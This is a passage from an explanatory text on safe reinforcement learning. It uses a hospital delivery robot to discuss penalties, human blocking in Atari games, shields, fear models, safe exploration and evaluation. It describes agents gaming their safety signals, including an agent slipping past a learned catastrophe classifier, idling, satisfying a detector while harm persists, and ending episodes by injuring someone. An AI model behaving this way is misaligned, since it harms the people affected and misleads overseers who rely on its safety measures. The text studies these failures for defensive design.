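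### When a large penalty makes the agent idle

A robot that parks when the penalty is 500 has correctly maximised its return, so the hospital should check whether the numbers it entered reflect its priorities. At 500, one injury counts as much as fifty lost deliveries. If the hospital agrees with that, and nobody suffers when medicines don't arrive, parking is the right decision.

Hospitals deliver medicines because patients need them, so the return of 0 for parking is probably too high. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 5 whenever medicine fails to arrive, including after an injury. The returns are then 6.5 − 0.1c in the short corridor, 3.85 − 0.01c in the long one and −5 for parking. The robot now takes the long corridor when the injury penalty c is between 29.4 and 885, so it no longer parks when c is 500. By counting a harm it had left out, the hospital has widened the useful range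 of c without reducing the penalty for injuries.

Removing the option to park would also stop the robot from idling, but the robot would then have to set off no matter how dangerous the corridors were. It would still make the trip if visiting hours raised the risk in both corridors to 0.3.

### Learning speed and stability

A penalty that leads to the right policy in theory can still prevent the agent from learning it. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and point to methods that adjust the penalty during training to keep it small but sufficient.

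A penalty can discourage exploration because an untrained agent makes more mistakes than a trained one. Suppose an untrained robot injures a patient on 5% of trips through the long corridor. With a penalty of 100, the average return from those trips is 9.5 − 6 − 5 = −1.5, so the robot learns to park. It then never gets the practice that would have reduced the risk to 1% and made the trips worthwhile. The robot can therefore become idle during training at penalties well below 390.

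A large, rare penalty also makes the average return hard to estimate. With a penalty of 100, a trained robot's return in the long corridor is 4 on 99 of every 100 trips and −106 on the other, for an average of 2.9. The robot needs roughly 57 trips before this average is two standard errors above zero, which is the return for parking. With a penalty of 300, the average is only 0.9 and the robot needs roughly 4,700 trips. The best policy is the same at both penalties, but recognising it takes about eighty times as much experience at the larger one.

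Large penalties cause a further problem for neural networks, which usually learn values by reducing the square of their error. If a network predicts a return of 4 and an injury leads to a return of −106, the squared error is 12,100, which can outweigh the errors from thousands of ordinary trips. The resulting update may also lower the network's estimates for similar but harmless states, such as an empty corridor.

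Some training software limits these errors by clipping rewards, replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. This can remove the effect of the penalty. After clipping, each ordinary step still gives a reward of −1, but the final step gives only 1 for a delivery and −1 for an injury, whether the penalty is 20 or a million. The short corridor then returns −0.2 and the long one −4.02, so the robot parks, or takes the short corridor if it has to choose one.

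Dividing every reward by the same number avoids this, because the thresholds depend only on ratios. With a penalty of 100, the largest loss on one step is 101, so dividing by 101 brings every reward within the limits. The reward for a delivery is then about 0.1 and each step subtracts about 0.01, so the network's errors can easily hide the difference between the two routes. A smaller penalty allows a smaller divisor. For example, a penalty of 40 is still above the first threshold and requires dividing only by 41.

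## Training the agent and checking what it learned

A model-free agent learns the value of its actions from experience alone, without a model that predicts their results, so it finds out that a state is bad by entering it. Suppose the delivery robot knows nothing about the corridors and receives a penalty of 100 for each injury. In the short corridor its return is 8 on nine trips in ten and −102 on the other, for an average of −3. The robot needs roughly 480 trips, and injures about 48 patients, before this average is two standard errors below zero, the return for parking.

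### Blocking actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a human could prevent this harm by watching the agent learn. They slowed down three Atari games, and whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, they trained a neural network to imitate the human's decisions, and it then blocked catastrophic actions for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

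Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent can avoid all three at the last moment, so the human needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier, when a human would see nothing to block.

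For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the action once the human stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode.

| Game | No oversight | Penalty only | Penalty and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Over 10,000 catastrophes | Far fewer, but never stopped | None |
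| Space Invaders | Over 10,000 catastrophes | Far fewer, but never stopped | None |
| Road Runner | Over 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | Far fewer, but never stopped | 0.0001 per frame |

The penalty failed because the agents forgot it. Once an agent avoids a state, it stops collecting examples of that state, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. Saunders and colleagues checked this in Pong by counting how often a blocked agent still attempted the forbidden move. While the agent was learning and choosing partly at random, it made about 0.012 attempts per episode. This fell to 0.003 when they stopped the learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness. When they removed the randomness but let the learning continue, it rose to 0.079. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three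 in ten. A hospital should therefore stop its robot learning before deployment and test the exact version it will use, since a version saved an hour later may behave differently.

Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where deaths are more varied and an agent can sometimes gain from them. By dying at the right moment, it replays part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that an early version of the classifier did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. In Pong, the classifier blocked every catastrophe even for agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

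The human labour depends on how often catastrophes come up:

hours = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human's time came to 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The researchers estimated that collecting examples would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must explore many rooms to find all the ledges it can fall from. They suggested involving the human only when the agent comes near danger or enters unfamiliar territory, but the software would then have to detect every such occasion.

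### Training in simulation

In a simulator, the robot can run into thousands of patients without hurting anyone. But no simulator matches the hospital exactly, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could simulate people well enough, because people change their behaviour in response to a machine.

The usual precaution is domain randomisation, in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail to keep an agent within a safety budget. The designer limits the average risk over all the versions, so a high risk in a few can go unnoticed. Suppose one simulated hospital in ten has wet floors, and the risk of injury in the long corridor is 0.13 in those hospitals and 0.01 in the others. The average risk is 0.022, which is within a budget of 0.05, but in a real hospital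 with wet floors the robot injures a patient on 13% of its trips.

Their method, SPiDR, adds a charge for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary safety cost. The software calculates v by having several versions of the simulator predict the next state and measuring how much the predictions vary. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulator is unreliable. The proof that the agent will be safe in reality holds only if λ, which the designer sets, is large enough and the gap between the simulator and the real world is limited.

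As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR's policies met the limit on both. On the race car they also earned more reward, because the domain randomisation policies drove faster and tended to overshoot the target. With another method designed for simulators that don't match reality, the Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest, whereas it never fell with SPiDR. The researchers ran the other method with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

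### Learned predictors of danger

Another possible remedy for the agent's forgetfulness is to store the memory of past catastrophes in a separate neural network. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) calls this network a fear model. It estimates F(s), the probability that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The software records the states that came just before each catastrophe and draws half the network's training examples from that record, so these examples never run out. When the agent learns the value of an action that leads to state s′, the software subtracts λF(s′) from that value, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

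One illustration of the method is a game in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it climbs too far. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stop in time, but gradually came to climb every time and kept falling off. With the fear model, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often did not produce the same improvement.

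The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to react. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a radius of 5 steps worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last 5 steps, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues then used a radius of 20. For the delivery robot at full speed, a radius of 1 step would flag only the state 3 cells from a patient, which is already irrecoverable. A radius of 2 steps would also flag the state 6 cells away, where the robot can still brake.

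The results in Atari games were mixed. Agents with the fear model earned more reward and died less often in Asteroids, and they learned to play Freeway, where the ordinary agent never scored. In Seaquest, they earned more reward but died about as often as the ordinary agent, so a designer who looked only at the reward could wrongly conclude that they had become safer.

Fear can also make an agent avoid useful work. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time near catastrophes, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where rewards run from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 with the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but could be as much as 0.4 with the λ of 40 used on the hill. The guarantee is therefore weak for a hospital robot, which spends much of its time close to patients. The fear model also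 needs examples of catastrophes before it can prevent more, so the first ones will be real unless they happen in a simulator.

### Shields

Software can use a prediction of danger to remove actions instead of penalising them. Researchers call this software a shield. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, describe the common form, in which the designer defines a set of safe states and the shield works out which actions to permit:

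A_safe(s) = {a : τ(s, a) is a safe state}

Here τ(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. This kind of shield is a restriction on actions that software computes from a definition of bad states. The hospital defines a collision, and the shield forbids full speed near a patient and allows it in an empty corridor. Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others let it choose and then replace any forbidden choice.

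The set of safe states has to exclude irrecoverable states as well as bad ones, or a shield that looks only one step ahead will let the robot go too fast to stop in time. When outcomes are random, the designer needs a risk threshold instead. A shield that removes any route with a risk of injury above 0.05 would still let the robot take the long corridor or park. In the runaway cart case, it would remove every option, so it would need a fallback, as an absolute bar would.

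Politowicz and colleagues object that these shields have to predict the next state, which requires an accurate model that designers often lack. They propose that designers list unsafe actions, so the shield only has to look them up. But whoever writes the list has to predict the results of actions in advance, and can overlook the same cases as someone who bans a corridor. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible result.

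A shield can learn its predictions from a penalty. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built one for an agent that carries a package across a simulated bridge. The agent can push people off the bridge, and people also fall into the water on their own. A reasoning module learned from corrections that the agent must not push anyone and must rescue people from the water, and that rescue comes first. A neural network learned to estimate each action's value for pushing from a signal for pushing people off the bridge. To filter for what Dargasz calls "moral safety", the shield removed any action whose estimate was above 0.8.

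In 1,000 test episodes, the agent always delivered the package. It also rescued someone in all 631 episodes where a person fell into the water. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of episodes where the two obligations conflicted. The shield therefore seems to have worked whenever it applied, and the pushes came from the priority given to rescue.

The shield caused a different failure when the agent had trained without it. On a map with two bridges, one blocked by a motionless person, the agent learned a route across the blocked bridge. Once Dargasz switched on the shield, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When she trained it with the shield on, it used the other bridge, delivered every time and pushed nobody. A designer who plans to use a shield should therefore include it in training.

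### Safe exploration

The robot can learn some things only in the real hospital, such as how patients react to it. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to keep an agent within a safety budget while it learns in its real environment.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that is cautious but not very good, which the designer can get from a simulator or old records. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

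Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.05 injuries per trip, and its cautious policy is to take the long corridor. It estimates that a new route through the laundry would cause 0.03 injuries per trip, give or take 0.03. The pessimistic estimate is 0.06, so the robot takes the long corridor. If further experience reduces the possible error to 0.01, the pessimistic estimate falls to 0.04 and the robot can try the laundry. It has to gain that experience within the budget, for example by entering the laundry only as far as it can go and still turn back safely.

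SOOPER does its riskier exploring in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to seek more reward without triggering the takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that every training episode stays within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the environment's true behaviour falls within the model's uncertainty bounds.

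SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy was trained on. It then learned on a real race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit. This limit applies to the expected cost, so it does not rule out individual collisions.

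Other theoretical work shows how such guarantees weaken. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the agent tries satisfies its constraints, where T is the number of training rounds. With δ at 0.00001, this lower bound is 99% for 1,000 rounds but only 90% for 10,000. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that must first estimate a safe policy. The algorithm limits violations while doing so and, with high probability, has none afterwards. An agent that starts without a safe policy may therefore do some harm before it finds one.

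### Robots and language models trained with costs

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, which trains one of these models to maximise its task reward while keeping each kind of safety cost within its own limit. Its designers also create training scenarios that provoke unsafe behaviour.

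*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces SafeVLA's general trade-off between reward and cost with a learned estimate of which states are beyond recovery. The safety training intervenes only in the states that this estimate flags. Over five test environments, it reduced the total safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The higher success rate suggests that the robot didn't reduce its cost just by becoming idle. A hospital would still need to know how many collisions remain, because a 57% reduction from a high number could leave too many.

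*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a learned video model that predicts task progress and collision risk, so the robot can learn from simulated collisions. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective and doesn't enforce limits once the robot is in use. *VLSA* adds a layer that applies explicit constraints to the robot's movements during use and needs no further training.

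For language models, the bad state is usually harmful text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness below a threshold. One neural network scores its answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores them for harm. If the average harm exceeds the threshold, the algorithm gives harm more weight in the next update.

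A limit on the average score can allow serious harm. Suppose harmless answers score −1 and the threshold is 0. A model that gives 99 harmless answers and one harmful answer that scores 50 has an average of −0.49, so it meets the limit. The cost model is also the only detector of harm during training, so training does not penalise any kind of harm it misses.

Language model agents can become more harmful without further training. *LCO* (2026) studies agents that revise their work in response to feedback. An agent's later attempts can be more helpful than its first but less safe, for example if it takes greater risks to complete the task. *LCO* treats the agent's decisions as maximising progress minus a penalty for side effects at each step, much like the penalties used for gridworld agents.

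### Measuring harm separately from the penalty

A fall in penalties during training is weak evidence that harm has fallen, because training favours any behaviour that avoids the penalty. The hospital needs a second measure that plays no part in training, such as nurses' incident reports or a daily check of patients for bruises. Suppose the two measures give these figures for every 1,000 trips:

| | Before training | After training |
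|---|---|---|
| Injuries that triggered the bumper | 40 | 4 |
| Injuries that nurses recorded | 50 | 20 |

Penalties fell by 90% but injuries by only 60%. The bumper registered 80% of injuries before training and 20% afterwards. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the bumper missing a larger share of injuries. If the hospital adds the nurses' reports to the penalty, it will need another independent measure for the next test.

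A developer who uses the same cost model to train and test a language model will miss the same harms both times, so the test should use a different cost model or human judges. It should also score harm and task performance separately, because a large gain in helpfulness can hide a loss of safety in a combined score.

### Comparing the agent with one that does nothing

The number of injuries means little without knowing what would have happened if the robot had stayed parked. On ordinary trips, the comparison for every 1,000 trips is:

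| Robot | Injuries | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty for injuries | 100 | 900 |
| Penalty of 100 | 10 | 990 |

The hospital has 90 fewer injuries with the penalised robot than with one that ignores injuries, but still ten more than it would have without a robot. In the runaway cart case, a parked robot would be present at about 800 injuries in 1,000 incidents, so a robot that blocks the cart and is present at 100 has prevented about 700.

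The comparison also identifies agents that are safe only because they don't do their task. Dargasz's agent pushed nobody in the 1,000 episodes it spent trying to enter a blocked bridge, but she also counted deliveries, which showed that it was failing at its task. For language model agents, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) treats quitting as a way to stay safe and scores safety and helpfulness separately. A tester can also compare how often an agent quits dangerous and harmless tasks. If the rates are similar, the agent has not learned to recognise danger.

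### Testing in unfamiliar situations

An agent that behaves as it did in training can still do more harm if its surroundings change. Dargasz placed her agent in the situation where rescuing one person could mean pushing another off the bridge, and left both drowning and pushing to chance. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. At 30%, it arrived in time in 413 episodes and pushed someone in 450. Dargasz argues that the priority remained sound because whoever taught it to the agent did not know these probabilities, but she accepts that the results at 30% might lead people to object to it.

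She also trained a comparison agent with the weighting method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The agent learned where on the map a person would fall into the water, and went there to wait. This helped on the training map, but the agent could wait in the wrong place on a different map.

A hospital should therefore reserve some conditions for testing, such as wet floors, visiting hours or a runaway cart. If it retrains the robot after a failed test, it needs new conditions for the next test.

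The hospital also needs to test the robot on enough trips. If the true risk of injury is 0.01 per trip, the robot has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without an injury. The hospital therefore needs about 300 injury-free trips to rule out a risk that high with reasonable confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a risk of 0.001. By the same calculation, a robot that completes ten trials without falling could still fall about a quarter of the time. Most of the hospital's test trips should take place in a simulator or with dummies. The hospital can learn more from each real trip by recording near misses, such as every time the robot cannot stop before reaching a patient's position.

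### Looking at how harm is distributed

Two robots that each injure ten patients in 1,000 trips can pose different dangers. One might have a 0.01 risk of injuring a patient on every trip, while the other has a 0.2 risk on the 50 trips that fall during visiting hours and no risk on the other 950. Their average risk is the same, but the hospital could make the second robot safe by parking it for an hour a day. The hospital should therefore break down injuries by place, time, severity and type of patient. If most of them happen to people who walk slowly, the result is unfair even if the average is acceptable.

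Agents trained in the same way can also differ in how much harm they do. With a short fear radius, some of Lipton and colleagues' agents balanced the pole for millions of steps while others kept dropping it. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the method works, and designers who train several agents have to test the one they will use.

The average at the end of training can also hide harm done earlier. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues use a stricter test and report the largest cost recorded at any point in training. But each recorded cost is normally an average over 128 episodes, so it can still hide a single very bad episode.

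### Recognising common failures

An agent can meet its safety target in ways the designer did not want. Each has a different effect on the results:

| Failure | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Idleness | Few injuries and few deliveries | Remove the danger and see if the agent works |
| Spending the whole budget | The injury rate stays at the limit | Lower the limit and see if injuries follow it |
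| Ending the episode early | Short episodes, with injuries after long delays | Count harm per hour and keep counting after the episode |
| Satisfying the detector | Penalties fall faster than injuries | Compare the detector with an independent record |

A robot may park because the penalty is too large, or because parking is the right response to real danger. Testing it with no patients in the corridor distinguishes the two explanations. The short route then has a return of 8, so a robot that still parks has not learned to tell a safe corridor from a dangerous one.

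If the robot has only a budget, injuries fall from 50 to 30 to 10 per 1,000 trips as the hospital lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.03 to 0.01. If it also has a penalty of 100, injuries stay at about 10 per 1,000 trips at all three limits.

An agent that loses reward at every step can gain by ending the episode early. Suppose the robot sets off down the short corridor and is blocked for 150 steps. If it waits and then delivers, its return is 10 − 152 = −142. If it injures a patient on the second step, the episode ends with a return of −102. The robot therefore gets a higher return by injuring someone, even though the penalty deters injuries on ordinary trips. The hospital could miss this in an average over all trips, but would see it by looking at delayed trips separately.

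Ending an episode when the agent finishes its task can also distort a comparison between agents. Both of Dargasz's agents carried out a rescue in every episode in which someone fell into the water. But someone fell in during 874 of 1,000 episodes for the comparison agent and only 631 for the reason-based agent, which often delivered its package first. Delivery ended the episode, so the results left out anyone who would have fallen in afterwards. On another map, the comparison agent learned to walk around the delivery point while someone needed rescuing, probably because reaching it would have ended the episode before a rescue. A real hospital keeps running after the robot makes a delivery, so the test should continue for a fixed time whatever the robot does.
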